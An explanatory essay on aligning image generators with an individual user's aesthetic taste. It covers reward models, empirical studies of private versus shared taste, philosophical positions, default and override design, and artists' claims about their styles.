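# Aligning creative AI with one person's taste

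## The problem, and how much of taste is personal

A generator is a model that produces images, text or music from a request. Aligning a generator with one person's taste means getting it to produce work that person likes, including in the many respects the request leaves open. Suppose Ruth and Omar both type "a cabin by a lake at dusk" into the same image generator. Ruth wants a grainy, underexposed photograph in which the water fills most of the frame. Omar wants a bright gouache illustration with clean outlines. Their prompt specifies the cabin, the lake and the hour, but not the medium, light, palette or framing. For these, the generator uses its default aesthetic, the look it produces when nobody asks for another. Ruth and Omar get much the same picture, and perhaps neither likes it.

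Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) argue in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* that liking an image is highly subjective and that people don't spell out all their preferences in a prompt. Their solution begins with PAMELA, a dataset of individual people's ratings of generated images. Whether a solution like this is worthwhile depends on what the tool has to learn and how much people's tastes differ.

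### Specification, taste and subject

The specification is what the user has said, through prompts, examples or corrections, about the result they want this time. It is almost always incomplete. If Ruth looks at her cabin picture and replies "darker", she is correcting that picture, perhaps because it is for the cover of a ghost story.

Taste is a person's relatively stable pattern of liking and disliking how works look, sound or read, as distinct from what they depict. If Ruth keeps choosing dim, grainy pictures for ghost stories, recipes and birthday cards, her choices reflect her taste. But if she asks for a "darker" picture only to suit a ghost story, a tool that mistakes the request for taste will darken her birthday cards too. She will also have to repeat her actual tastes in every prompt if the tool treats them as instructions for a single picture.

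Ruth may also want a particular subject, such as her grandmother's cabin, which no general-purpose generator has been trained on. Maerten and colleagues point out that most work on "personalised" image generation has dealt with this problem. With well-known methods such as DreamBooth and Textual Inversion, the user supplies a few photographs of a particular dog, face or object, and the generator learns to show it in new scenes. Such a method can render the cabin faithfully but in a style that Ruth can't stand.

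The line between taste and subject is blurry. Someone may like a photograph of the sea partly for the light on the water and partly because it reminds them of childhood summers, and a single rating of the photograph mixes the two. This affects how to read the evidence on private taste below.

### How people's preferences get into a generator

Developers usually train a generator in two stages. In the first stage for images, they take a very large collection of captioned pictures, add random noise to each one, and train a neural network to remove the noise, given the caption. To make a new picture, the trained network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, with the user's prompt in place of the caption. (A text generator learns instead to predict the next fragment of a word.) This stage teaches the network which pictures go with which words, but not which pictures people like.

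That comes in the second stage, preference tuning. The developers show people two outputs for the same prompt and ask which they prefer, which is called a pairwise comparison. From many thousands of these comparisons they train a reward model, a second network that scores an output for a given prompt. They then adjust the generator so that its outputs score higher, usually with a penalty that keeps it from changing too much. Maerten and colleagues list several alternatives. In Direct Preference Optimization, the developers adjust the generator directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In inference-time optimisation, they leave the generator unchanged and search for a high-scoring output for each request.

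A reward model returns scores, but people give choices, so something has to connect the two. The usual connection is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two outputs' scores into the probability that a person prefers one of them:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If image A scores 2.0 and image B scores 1.0, the gap is 1 and the probability that A is chosen is 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 0.73, so A should win about 73 of 100 comparisons. Equal scores give 50 in 100, and a gap of 3 gives about 95. Adding ten points to every score changes nothing, because the probability depends only on the gap. Training the reward model means adjusting its scores until the probabilities fit people's actual choices as closely as possible.

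If 100 people compare A with B and 60 choose A, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41. This gap is right if all 100 people slightly prefer A and waver from one occasion to the next. But the gap would be the same if 60 people always chose A and 40 always chose B. A generic reward model cannot represent this difference, because it predicts how much people in general will like an output and gives that output the same score for every user. Its ranking of this pair is wrong for the 40 who always choose B, and a generator tuned to raise the score will move toward A for all 100. Maerten and colleagues criticize existing reward models for learning an aggregated notion of "good" from datasets that mostly treat variation between users as noise. A personal reward model predicts how much one person will like an output, so it can rank A and B differently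 for different users.

So the case for personal models rests on an empirical question. When people disagree about pictures, is it wavering, or is it taste?

### Telling private taste from noise

Psychologists studied how much of taste is personal long before generative AI existed, and many concluded that standards of facial beauty are widely shared. *Once More* (Hönekopp, 2006) quotes several papers that make this claim and argues that the statistic behind it, Cronbach's alpha, cannot support it. Alpha indicates how closely the average ratings from one group of judges would match those from another group of the same size. Averages become more reliable as groups grow, even when individuals agree only weakly. With 80 judges whose ratings correlate with each other at only 0.10, alpha is 0.90. Anyone who builds a dataset of averaged image scores can make the same mistake, because the averages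 will look reliable even if they match hardly anyone's taste.

To separate private taste from noise, every judge has to rate everything at least twice, because either can lower the agreement between judges. Suppose that two people's ratings correlate at only 0.40. If each person's ratings also correlate at 0.40 with their own ratings from a week earlier, then the two people agree with each other as well as they agree with themselves, and all of their stable taste is shared.

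In each of Hönekopp's three experiments, judges rated photographs of faces for attractiveness from 1 to 7, then rated them all again a week later in a new order. He split the variance, the total spread of the ratings, by source. Shared taste is the part that comes from differences between the faces' average scores, and private taste is the part that comes from a judge's repeated departures from the average on particular faces. If Anne rates Mary two points higher than the other judges do, the difference counts as private taste if it recurs the next week and as noise if it doesn't.

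| Hönekopp's experiment | Faces | Judges | Shared taste | Private taste | Judge's overall level | Random error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 Caucasian | 30 Caucasian | 34.0% | 32.7% | 12.6% | 18.2% |
| 2 | 60 (20 Asian, 20 Black, 20 Caucasian) | 31 (10 Asian, 11 Black, 10 Caucasian) | 26.3% | 33.3% | 15.2% | 21.9% |
| 3 | 54 Caucasian | 100 students | 32.9% | 25.8% | 18.5% | 19.2% |

The few per cent missing from each row come almost entirely from judges who rated a little higher or lower in one session than in the other. "Overall level" is the tendency of some judges to give low marks to every face. It may reflect only how they use the scale, or it may mean that they like faces less. Hönekopp found some support for real differences in liking. In the third experiment, judges who gave lower marks also tended to look at the faces for a shorter time, though the correlations were small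 (0.23 to 0.31). This doesn't matter for a tool that has to choose between two outputs, because marking everything down does not change which one a person prefers. Leaving overall level aside, private taste made up 49%, 56% and 44% of the stable variance in the three experiments. Counting overall level as private taste raises the figures to 57%, 65% and 57%.

An even split between shared and personal taste still allows for large disagreements. In the second experiment, at least one judge ranked the face with the highest average first out of 60, and another ranked it 30th. For nearly every face in the three experiments, some judges' rankings were at least this far apart. *Why Beauty Really is in the Eye of the Beholder*, from Neuroscience News, reported a similar estimate from a study of twins, about 50% agreement on faces. Even identical twins disagreed, and the researchers attributed the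 differences mostly to personal experience.

### What the shares mean for a predictor

The percentages become easier to use as limits on how well a reward model could possibly do. Treat a person's rating of a picture as the sum of a shared part, a private part and noise, none of them correlated with the others. If a model predicts one of these parts perfectly, its correlation with the whole rating is the square root of that part's share of the variance. (The covariance of a part with the sum is just the part's own variance, and dividing by the two standard deviations leaves the square root.)

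Suppose 30% of the variance in ratings is shared, 50% is private and 20% is noise. A perfect generic predictor captures only the shared part, so its correlation with one person's ratings is √0.30, or about 0.55, and more data from other people can't raise that limit. A perfect personal predictor also captures the private part and reaches √0.80, or about 0.89. No predictor can reach 1, because the noise comes from people's inconsistency in their own ratings, which can't be predicted. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the generic predictor would pick the picture this person rates higher in about 68% of pairs, and the personal predictor would do so in about 85%.

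Excluding each judge's overall rating level, the same calculation for Hönekopp's first experiment gives limits of about 0.63 for a generic predictor of facial attractiveness and 0.89 for a personal one.

### How the split changes with what people look at

Faces are unusual, and the balance between shared and personal taste depends heavily on what people are judging. Vessel and Rubin (2010), in *Beauty and the beholder*, started from the observation that people agree well about pictures of real scenes. The agreement might come from how the scenes look, or from what they mean to people, since most people associate similar things with a beach or a car park. To separate these explanations, Vessel and Rubin made new abstract images and had observers choose between two images at a time. They measured agreement by correlating the choices of every pair of observers. Chamberlain (2022), in *The interplay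 of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics*, gives this agreement as 46% for real-world scenes and 20% for abstract images. Noise does not explain the drop, because each observer's choices in the first half of the session matched those in the second half well for both sets of images.

*Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) extended the comparison to faces, natural landscapes, building exteriors, building interiors and artworks. In the first experiment, each participant saw only one of these kinds of image. In the second, the same people judged both landscapes and building exteriors, the best matched pair, so any difference in agreement could not come from differences between groups of participants. *Beautiful nature* (Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, 2018) describes two tasks. People rated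 how pleasing they found an image, and they pressed keys rapidly to keep their favourites on the screen for longer, which measures how much effort they will make to see an image. In both tasks, people agreed most about faces, then landscapes, and very little about architecture or art.

The figures are in a later paper by one of the same researchers, Isik and Vessel (2019), in *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment*. They correlate each person's ratings with the average ratings of everyone else, and report 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for landscapes, 0.38 to 0.40 for architecture and 0.31 for artworks. This measure happens to be very close to the limit on a generic predictor, because the average of many other people is about the best guess that a generic model could make. A flawless model of what the crowd likes would correlate with a typical person's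 liking for artworks at little more than 0.3. Here too noise is not the culprit, since Vessel and colleagues found people about equally consistent with themselves in every domain. (Chamberlain reports the 2018 results on another scale, with the same order: 66% agreement for faces, 29% for landscapes, 12% for architecture and 8% for art.)

Another group, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), found a similar pattern in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*. They applied Hönekopp's method to 95 women's ratings of 100 abstract artworks and 100 faces. Private taste accounted for 75% of stable taste in the artworks and 40% in the faces. Taste in video seems closer to taste in art than to taste in nature photographs in how personal it is. Isik and Vessel showed 50 people half-minute clips of dance and landscapes, twice each, and the correlation between one person's ratings and the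 average of the others' ranged from 0.31 to 0.54. More of the repeatable variance was private than shared, even for the landscape clips.

It is less clear why the material matters so much. Vessel and colleagues suggest that people come to value the same features in faces and landscapes because these affect everyone's everyday decisions in much the same way, while buildings and paintings do not. But a division between nature and human artefacts looks too simple, because people also tend to agree about vases, which are man-made. In *On the beauty of vases*, raters' scores for vase shapes correlated at 0.64 with the average of the other raters' scores, which is higher than the figure for landscapes. The paper's explanation is that people differ less over form than over content.

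If that is right, it weakens the case for personal taste as defined here. Private liking for a painting would partly be liking for what it shows or brings to mind, and a tool that learned only how Ruth likes things to look would miss that part. The abstract images suggest otherwise, because they depict nothing and people agreed about them less than about real scenes. But Vessel and Rubin's explanation, as described in *Taxonomy of Individual Variations in Aesthetic Responses to Fractal Patterns*, is that ambiguous images bring different meanings to mind for different people. None of these experiments cleanly separates style from meaning, so the private shares are best treated as upper estimates of what a model of visual style alone could capture. They are still large. If only half of the private taste that Leder and colleagues measured in abstract art were about how it looks, that half would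 be larger than the entire shared part.

These figures are all averages over people, and some people's taste is much closer to the average than others'. Goree, Khoo and Crandall (2023), in *Correct for Whom?*, asked 165 people which of two photographs they enjoyed more, for 16,548 pairs in all, and compared the answers with other raters' average scores for the same photographs. The scores predicted the answer 57.5% of the time for the person they fitted best and under 29% of the time for the person they fitted worst. There were three possible outcomes (one photograph, the other, or no preference), and random guessing would have done better than the scores for 12 people. Part of the error may come from the wording, since the earlier raters judged "aesthetic" quality, not enjoyment. But all 165 people were asked the same question, so the wording does not easily explain why the scores fitted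 some of them much better than others. Demographic details mostly did not explain it either.

### Where most liking is shared

In some domains a personal model has little to add. If the earlier example is changed so that 70% of the variance is shared, 10% is private and 20% is noise, a perfect generic predictor reaches 0.84 and a perfect personal one still reaches 0.89. A real personal model can easily lose this small gain, because it has to estimate a person's private taste from a handful of judgements. If the random error in that estimate is measured on a scale where the total variance of the ratings is 1, an error variance of 0.11 wipes out the personal model's advantage in the 70/10/20 domain. In the 30/50/20 domain the personal model stays ahead until the error variance reaches 1.33, about twelve times as much. So a tool that makes portraits or scenic views has good reason to rely on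 shared taste until it has learned its user's taste well, while a tool that makes abstract art has much less reason to do so.

The private share of taste, however, depends on which faces people are judging. Hönekopp split each of his sets in two, with the faces of middling average attractiveness in one half and the most and least attractive in the other. Private taste fell to 35% of the stable variance among the extremes and rose to 84% among the middling faces. The private part itself was nearly the same in both halves (0.68 for the extremes, 0.64 for the middling faces). The shared part dropped from 1.26 among the extremes to 0.13 among the middling faces, because people on average like the middling faces about equally.

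Preference tuning probably does something similar to a generator's output by removing pictures that nearly everyone dislikes, leaving candidates that the average person finds about equally good. The face raters didn't judge generated images, so the comparison is only suggestive, but Hönekopp's numbers give an idea of the size of the effect. If the random error for the middling faces is the same as the average over his three experiments, about 0.43, then a perfect generic predictor could reach a correlation of only about 0.33 among those faces, while a perfect personal predictor could reach about 0.80. Even for faces, then, a crowd's score is useful for discarding bad pictures but predicts poorly which of the rest Ruth would pick.

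## Deciding whose taste the tool should serve

Predicting which picture Ruth would pick matters only if the tool should give her that picture. It could instead serve most people, people with trained judgement, the company that built it, or whoever will see the picture.

### The user and the majority

The case for serving the user's taste is the simplest. Ruth asked for the cabin and will hang it over her own desk, so if it is hideous, other people are barely affected. *Position* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) adds that people increasingly use generators as creative tools, like Photoshop, and that a creative tool extends its user's agency. On this view, a generator may follow what most people like where the user hasn't stated a preference, but it has to give way when the user asks for something else.

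This assumes that Ruth has something in mind. *Made by and for humans?* (Arielli, 2024) borrows two terms from classical rhetoric to distinguish users who do from users who don't. In ekphrasis, the user already has an image in her head, and she describes it and corrects the results until they match. In hypotyposis, she writes a vivid description without a particular image in mind and lets the machine supply one. Casual users often work in the second way and professionals in the first, and one person can move from one to the other as she refines a picture. Arielli compares the second case to hiring an architect. The client can't be expected to know beforehand what the house should look like, and a good designer has some authority to propose things.

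When the user has no view, the tool still needs a default, and the majority's taste is a reasonable one, at least until the developer knows something about her. It is a weaker default for art than for faces and landscapes, because people agree less about art.

A reward model may not represent the taste of a majority, either. Guo and colleagues describe how the developers of HPSv3, a reward model for images, gathered their data. Nearly 89% of the annotators were between 18 and 40, and to qualify, they had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time. The developers then trained only on pairs of images where confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%. The model therefore reflects the taste of mostly young people screened for agreement with experts, and its training data excludes the contested pairs, where private taste shows.

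### Experts, and whether taste can be right

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave an old defence of screening by experts in his essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). He granted that a feeling of pleasure can't be false, but thought everyone would find some comparisons absurd, such as ranking the minor poet John Ogilby as Milton's equal. He based the standard of taste on the joint verdict of good critics, who notice fine differences, have long practice, have compared many works, and judge with good sense and without prejudice. He illustrated the first quality with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste a cask of wine. One detects a hint of leather, the other a hint of iron. The company laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong.

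The story applies well to generators too. An illustrator will notice that the shadows in Ruth's picture fall in two directions, while Ruth may notice only after looking at it for a week. The illustrator is then predicting what Ruth will come to see, and a developer who pays for that expert judgement is helping her.

But Hume also thought that some differences of taste come from temperament, age or the customs of a country, and that no standard can settle them. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being mistaken at any age. So on Hume's account, good critics can reject the botched cabins, but they can't tell Ruth to prefer Omar's gouache to her grainy photograph.

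Immanuel Kant drew a different distinction, between the agreeable and the beautiful, in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). Someone who says that Canary wine is agreeable should accept the correction "agreeable to me", but someone who calls a building beautiful asks everyone to agree with him, although he has no rule that could prove him right and knows that many people won't. If Kant is right, Ruth's ratings may record only what she finds agreeable, and a tool that fits them perfectly may have nothing to do with beauty.

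Kant's claim doesn't justify a universal aesthetic standard for generators, because it is about how others ought to respond, and no count of how they do respond can settle that. He says that a person who doesn't find a poem beautiful won't let a hundred people who admire it force the judgement on him, because he has to judge for himself. A Kantian would therefore refuse to let a majority score or a panel of artists replace Ruth's own judgement. But he would dispute any advertised claim that the tool makes beautiful pictures, because pleasing Ruth doesn't show that it does.

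The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu thought that Kant had mistaken the habits of one social class for a feature of the human mind. For *Distinction* (1979), he drew on a survey of more than 1,200 people in France in the 1960s. Respondents judged which subjects would make a beautiful photograph. People with little schooling tended to choose subjects like a sunset or a first communion, while people with more schooling were more willing to choose cabbages or the bark of a tree. Bourdieu concluded that taste marks people's class and that they use it to set themselves apart.

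This is a problem for Hume, because it suggests that his good critics are people with similar schooling. It is a problem for the user too, since Ruth may like underexposed photographs partly because she likes being the sort of person who likes them. But that doesn't give anyone else a better claim to choose the picture that hangs over her desk, because everyone's taste has a social cause, including the developer's.

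Arielli accepts that taste has these social roots and treats them as something for a system to learn. Whether a viewer finds a picture beautiful or kitsch depends partly on culture and on the wish for social distinction. Since there is no single "ground truth", a system with a sense of bad taste would have to work out who would find a picture kitsch. Arielli also warns that a generator built on average preferences is likely to produce kitsch, such as pictures of sunsets, which people enjoy at first and then find dull.

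### The developer's own taste

Some developers openly tune a model to a chosen look instead of to average taste. BFL's *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, the release note for an image generator that Black Forest Labs built with the company Krea, describes the model as "opinionated" and meant to avoid the oversaturated "AI look". Guo and colleagues report that Krea's team tuned the model to their own preferences because they thought averaging people's tastes produces a compromise that pleases nobody. For example, someone who loves fashion photography and someone who loves minimalist drawings can each be happy with a model tuned for them alone, but a model tuned to a mix of their judgements suits neither.

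Whether this is true depends on how quickly people's liking for a picture falls as it moves away from their ideal. Suppose styles run from 0 (bare) to 10 (lush), and half the users like 2 best while the other half like 8. If displeasure grows as the square of the distance, a default of 5 gives everyone a displeasure of 3², or 9. A default of 2 gives half the users 0 and the other half 6², or 36, for an average of 18. The compromise is nobody's favourite, but it gives the lowest average displeasure. If people instead like only styles within one step of their ideal and are indifferent to the rest, nobody likes a default of 5, and half the users like a default of 2 or 8. Krea's argument fits this second kind of taste. A person making a slide for a meeting probably has the first kind, and an art director probably has the second.

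BFL claims that FLUX.1 Krea matches the company's closed model FLUX1.1 [pro] in human preference assessments. Those assessments combine many people's preferences, so the result shows that a curated taste can be popular, but it doesn't show that averaging people's tastes fails. Guo and colleagues found that FLUX.1 Krea followed prompts for unconventional looks better than the other Flux versions they tried, though they think this may be because it started from a version that had not yet gone through preference tuning.

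None of this helps Omar if he dislikes Krea's look, since he has only swapped one house style for another. Developer taste is easiest to defend when people can choose among many tools that differ openly, as readers choose among magazines, and hard to defend when a company presents its own taste as objective quality.

Krea has since changed its approach. In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues complain that image generators have converged on a narrow set of default aesthetics, and they set out to give users a wide range of styles and the means to move among them. They object to filtering training images by aesthetic scores because the filters can discard deliberately blurry photographs. The developer's taste still influences the model, since Krea's team finishes part of the training on a small set of images picked by hand.

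### The client or the audience

People often use creative tools to make things for someone else. If Omar designs a poster for a children's choir, his own taste should count for less, because the children and their parents will look at it for a month. Serving the audience usually doesn't conflict with serving Omar, since he wants to please the choir and includes that in his prompt. The two do conflict when someone else has authority over the job, such as a publisher who commissioned the poster and wants it to match a series.

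In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan proposes aligning AI systems with standards that suit their social role, rather than with anyone's preferences, and having everyone with a stake negotiate those standards. Li's research brief *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (2026) builds on this proposal and gives the example of a hospital, where nurses and physicians work to partly different professional norms that would be lost if a developer pooled their preferences. A newspaper's graphics desk is a similar case in creative work, since a map of a flood has to be accurate even if the editor would prefer a more dramatic one. But it is hard to find anyone but Ruth with a stake in how the picture over her desk looks, so in her case negotiation amounts to asking her.

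### Which of the user's wants

A tool meant to serve its user could follow that person's instructions, preferences, interests or values, which Li, drawing on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, treats as different targets for an AI system. Preferences can be either revealed preferences, which people show in their choices, or ideal preferences, which they would have if they were rational and informed. Intentions, or what a person means by an instruction, are also distinct from these.

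Suppose Omar has written a comic novel about a family funeral and asks for "a bright, cheerful cover with a big sun". The possible targets lead to five different covers.

| What the tool follows | What that is in Omar's case | The cover he gets |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The words he typed | An enormous beaming sun |
| Intention | Browsers should see that the book is funny | Solemn mourners with ice creams under a blazing sky |
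| Revealed preference | For a month he has saved only thriller covers | A shadowy figure beneath a streetlamp |
| Ideal preference | If he knew that three rival comedies had suns on their covers, he would want something else | A funny cover without a sun |
| Interest | What is good for him, whatever he thinks | A cover with a title legible at thumbnail size and no recognisable aunt |

His saved thrillers show that revealed preferences can mislead, since he may have been studying the competition. Li points out that people's choices reflect their options and trade-offs as well as their values, and cites two experiments in which about half of the participants chose in ways that standard models of rational preference can't account for. People's preferences also adapt to their constraints. Someone who has only ever seen glossy generated pictures may choose the least glossy of four. A developer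 who reads that choice as a taste for mild gloss is mistaking the limits of the options for the person's taste.

Ideal preferences avoid these errors in principle, but someone has to imagine what a better-informed Omar would want, and they may be tempted to assume he would share their taste. Judging his interests is riskier still. For example, a developer might sincerely believe that Omar would be better off learning to draw.

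For the piece in hand, the tool should give the most weight to the person's intention. When the request and its context leave the look open, past choices are fallible evidence of taste. The ideal preference is most useful for working out what to tell the person. The tool can tell Omar about the three rival suns and let him decide, so that he forms an informed preference himself and the tool doesn't have to imagine one. It can bring up his interests in the same way, by warning him that the title disappears at small sizes.

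### Overriding a request and filling a silence

Guo and colleagues mainly object that developers put a universal standard ahead of what the user has asked for. In their tests, generators tuned for general appeal often returned conventionally attractive pictures even when the prompt asked for ugly or unhappy ones. They describe the standard as the taste of an imaginary average person whom no real user resembles. They call the effect on users "reversed alignment" because people end up adapting to the model and the collective preference in it. They also suspect that some of what passes for human preference is corporate caution, since cheerful, polished pictures protect a company from lawsuits and bad publicity.

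The practical defence of a pleasing standard is that most people who type six words want something nice, and that many of the "ugly" features in question are faults. Guo and colleagues reply that, of the dimensions they varied, only a lack of clarity could count as a technical flaw, and photographers blur pictures on purpose to convey motion or mood. They also object to sacrificing a minority's experience to please the majority. Their best reply is that the sacrifice is unnecessary, because Google's image model Nano Banana did well on both conventional and deliberately unattractive pictures. A tool could therefore give Ruth the murky pictures she asks for without making Omar's any less bright. One closed commercial model is enough to show that the trade-off is avoidable, though not that avoiding it is cheap or easy.

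The two sides disagree less than the paper's term "aesthetic authoritarianism" suggests. Guo and colleagues accept a majority default as long as explicit requests can override it, and a defender of pleasing defaults has no reason to refuse such requests. The case is harder when Ruth's prompt doesn't specify a look but the tool has a record of what she has liked before. Respect for her autonomy doesn't clearly settle what the tool should do, because she hasn't asked for grain today. A wrong guess about her taste can override her as surely as a majority default can, and she may find it harder to object to because it resembles what she likes.

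When a user leaves a choice open, the tool has to fill it in, and a guess based on her taste is more likely to give her something she enjoys. The tool should therefore use her predicted taste only while it predicts her choices better than the house style does, and she should be able to see the prediction and switch it off.

### When a score replaces the value

Any score, personal or generic, raises a more general worry. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for what happens when people start reasoning with a simplified, usually numerical, version of a rich and subtle value in place of the value itself. Guo and colleagues summarise his examples, which include step counts, grade point averages, and likes and shares. People adopt the number because it is crisp and easy to compare, but doing so changes the goal of the activity. Someone who started walking for pleasure now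 walks to raise her step count, and she has given up some of her autonomy to whoever designed the counter.

Guo and colleagues call the reduction of aesthetics to one reward score a classic case of value capture. The term doesn't fit perfectly, because Nguyen is writing about people who take a metric to heart, and a generator in training has no richer values to lose. Any capture would happen to the people who build or use the tool. A research team may come to define a good picture as one with a high reward score, especially if rival teams publish their scores. A user like Ruth may do the same if the tool prints a score such as "94% your taste" under every image, and may start picking a 94 over an 88 without looking closely at either.

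That example involves a personal reward model, so value capture is a reason not to let any score, personal or generic, decide the final result. Developers do need some measure to tune or test anything, as defenders of scores usually point out, and a rough one is better than none. But a developer can use a score to narrow a thousand candidates to six, hide the score, and let Ruth choose among the six.

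Li's brief suggests a further protection. It describes a distinction between "thin" values, which come with little justification, and "thick" ones, which come with reasons to hold them. Ruth's thumbs-up on a grainy photograph is thin, while the comment "I like it because it looks like a snapshot someone found in a drawer" is thicker because it gives her reason, which implies that she won't want grain on a picture of a new kitchen.

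### Whether a tool should match human taste at all

In *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem*, the philosopher Helliwell (2024) questions an assumption shared by almost everyone above, that a closer match with human taste is better. People usually discuss the value alignment problem, how to get AI systems to fit human values, in moral terms. Helliwell argues that the problem as usually framed also covers aesthetic values, that AI may well diverge from people on these, and that we should not want full agreement. This supports what the philosopher Martin Peterson calls moderate value alignment, the view that AI should share some but not all human values.

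In *The Art of Misalignment*, an AITEC Philosophy Podcast interview about the paper, she explains how the divergence could arise. AI image classifiers can rely more on texture where people rely more on shape. Such a system might infer from people's love of landscape paintings that they love green.

Usually that would only be a nuisance, but people's present values are incomplete, and audiences have disliked work they later came to admire. The interviewers give Van Gogh and *The Rite of Spring* as examples. A system in 1913 that gave listeners exactly what they then enjoyed would not have written Stravinsky's ballet. Helliwell's own example of a new value, or something close to one, is weirdness. Early image generators drew hands with too many fingers and put facial features in the wrong places, errors no human artist would make, and some artists became interested in those errors.

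One of Helliwell's interviewers objects that the listeners of 1913 may already have had the relevant values and only needed the music to discover them. If so, a fully aligned system would have served those values and written the piece. Helliwell answers that such a system would learn people's values from their behaviour and stated preferences, so it could not learn a value that nobody yet shows any sign of holding. If someone found a way for it to do so, she would concede the point.

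Her answer counts against current methods, which learn from ratings and choices. But later generations went on ignoring far more rejected works than they came to love, so a mismatch with present taste is weak evidence of new value. The argument also doesn't defend the glossy default look, which misses Ruth's taste by being too familiar, because Helliwell is defending unfamiliar work. She also allows in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast interview that a person using an ordinary image generator may well want it to fit their own aesthetic values. The argument does support leaving some room for pictures that Ruth's record would not predict.

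Arielli reaches a similar conclusion using music as the example. A system aligned with average preferences would write songs with a verse, bridge and chorus. One that went far beyond those preferences might write something like Arnold Schoenberg's twelve-tone works, which a small, well-trained audience enjoys and most people find unbearable. Arielli suggests letting listeners adjust the complexity, or giving them chances to develop a taste for the new material. The adjustable setting is more practical because listeners can decide how much strangeness they want each time. Arielli also worries that fitting a tool closely to one person's taste may enclose them in an aesthetic echo chamber, though that is a question of how a tool changes taste over time.

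### Harmful content and disliked styles

A tool can serve a user's taste without making everything she asks for. Helliwell uses a thought experiment to show why. Some restaurants serve dinner in the dark, and diners notice things about the food that they would otherwise miss. An AI system might see the aesthetic value in this and decide to extend it by permanently damaging people's sight. Nobody should allow this, even though the plan is creative and the experience might be profound.

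Limits like this concern harm, which developers easily confuse with unpleasantness. Guo and colleagues say that a lot of earlier safety research labelled images as "self-harm" or "violence" purely because they showed negative emotions. But a picture of a grieving face can be unpleasant without showing any injury. A useful test is to change a picture's style but keep its content. A picture that gives instructions for making a weapon remains dangerous in pastel colours. If brightening the sky removes the objection to a picture of a derelict street, the objection was to the style.

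The test has exceptions, because style can be part of the harm. A cartoon of a politician taking a bribe is satire, but a photorealistic version may be a forgery that deceives people through its realism. The right limits also depend on the audience. Guo and colleagues discuss a system called AttriCtrl, whose developers propose letting administrators set different safety levels for different age groups. A school could then choose stricter limits for its pupils without the developer imposing them on every adult.

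### What living artists can claim

Suppose Omar's favourite pictures are all by one working illustrator. He can upload a few of them and ask for more. Lee and colleagues describe a style-reference system of this kind, which takes the style or mood of one or more images while carrying over as little of their content as possible. The illustrator never agreed to this use of her work. She may have a claim against the service, even though she isn't the person whose taste the tool should serve.

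Her legal claim to the style is weak. Copyright generally protects particular works, not styles, and artists have always learned by imitation. She has a stronger claim if the output closely copies one of her pictures, or if someone sells it under her name. Courts and legislatures in different countries have not agreed on the separate question of whether developers may train on copies of her work without permission.

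Her moral claims go further. Arielli notes the controversy over using human work to build systems that may make that work unnecessary. A human imitator needs years to learn her line and can then take only so many commissions, while a generator can supply thousands of people in an afternoon. It seems reasonable for her to ask that developers get her consent and pay her if they sell imitation of her as a feature, and that they give her a way to keep her name out of prompts. Arielli also reports the concern that generated content could damage artists' careers and so cut off the supply of new styles, which would affect Omar too.

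She can't reasonably claim to own everything Omar likes about her pictures. Nobody owns flat colour, thin outlines or low horizons, and a tool may learn that he enjoys them. But if most of his examples come from her, a model of his taste will become a model of her style, even if nobody types her name. A careful developer would check for that and draw on a wider range of work with the same qualities.

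### A default, an override and a way to settle conflicts

If a request doesn't specify a look and the developer has no evidence about the user, the tool should start with a look that most people accept, label it as a house style, and offer a few very different alternatives. As evidence builds up, the tool should replace the house style with its prediction of the user's taste, and it should do this sooner for abstract art than for portraits.

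Anything the user says about the look of this piece, or about who it is for, overrides both the house style and her predicted taste, even if she gives no reason.

When Ruth's request conflicts with her record, the tool follows the request. If she asks for a bright birthday card, she gets one, and the tool leaves her record alone unless she keeps asking for brightness in unrelated jobs. If her words are ambiguous, the tool shows her both readings. On a job for a paying client, the tool follows the client's brief and uses the user's taste to decide whatever the brief leaves open. Limits on harm, deception and copying other people's work take priority over all of this. When a request crosses one of these limits, the tool should refuse openly and never hand over a prettier picture as if it were the one she asked for.

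Guo and colleagues could accept the default and the override, since both are close to their own position. A follower of Hume would want good critics to choose the house style, but could let Ruth keep her grain. BFL, which argues for an opinionated model, would object to the inoffensive default because the company set out to escape looks chosen to be acceptable to most people. Anyone persuaded by Bourdieu will doubt that a predicted taste deserves deference just because it is Ruth's, and may value the alternatives on the screen more than the prediction. Helliwell's argument is a reason not to rely on the prediction every time the user leaves something unspecified. Zhi-Xuan disagrees most directly with the rule, rejecting the user's preferences as the starting point. On that view, the people who will walk past Omar's poster every day should have a say in the standards the tool follows, even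 if he doesn't think to mention them.

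## Finding out what taste a generator already has

Someone has to find out what a tool's house style is before the tool can label it or replace it with Ruth's taste. Developers rarely write the style down, because no one person decides it. They filter training images, hire annotators, throw away some of the annotators' answers and tune the generator on the rest, and each of these choices shapes the style.

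### Filtering the training images

Developers collect billions of captioned pictures from the web, too many to look at, so they use a small model to score how attractive each picture is and discard those with low scores. The best-known scorer is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor. Christoph Schuhmann, a German schoolteacher, built it in 2022 for LAION, a non-profit he had founded to publish open datasets. It predicts how people would rate a picture from 1 to 10, using a numerical summary of the picture from CLIP, a network that matches images with text. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on images that had passed the Predictor, and researchers also use it to grade generated pictures. Outsiders can't tell how many current generators it has influenced, because developers now disclose little about their training data.

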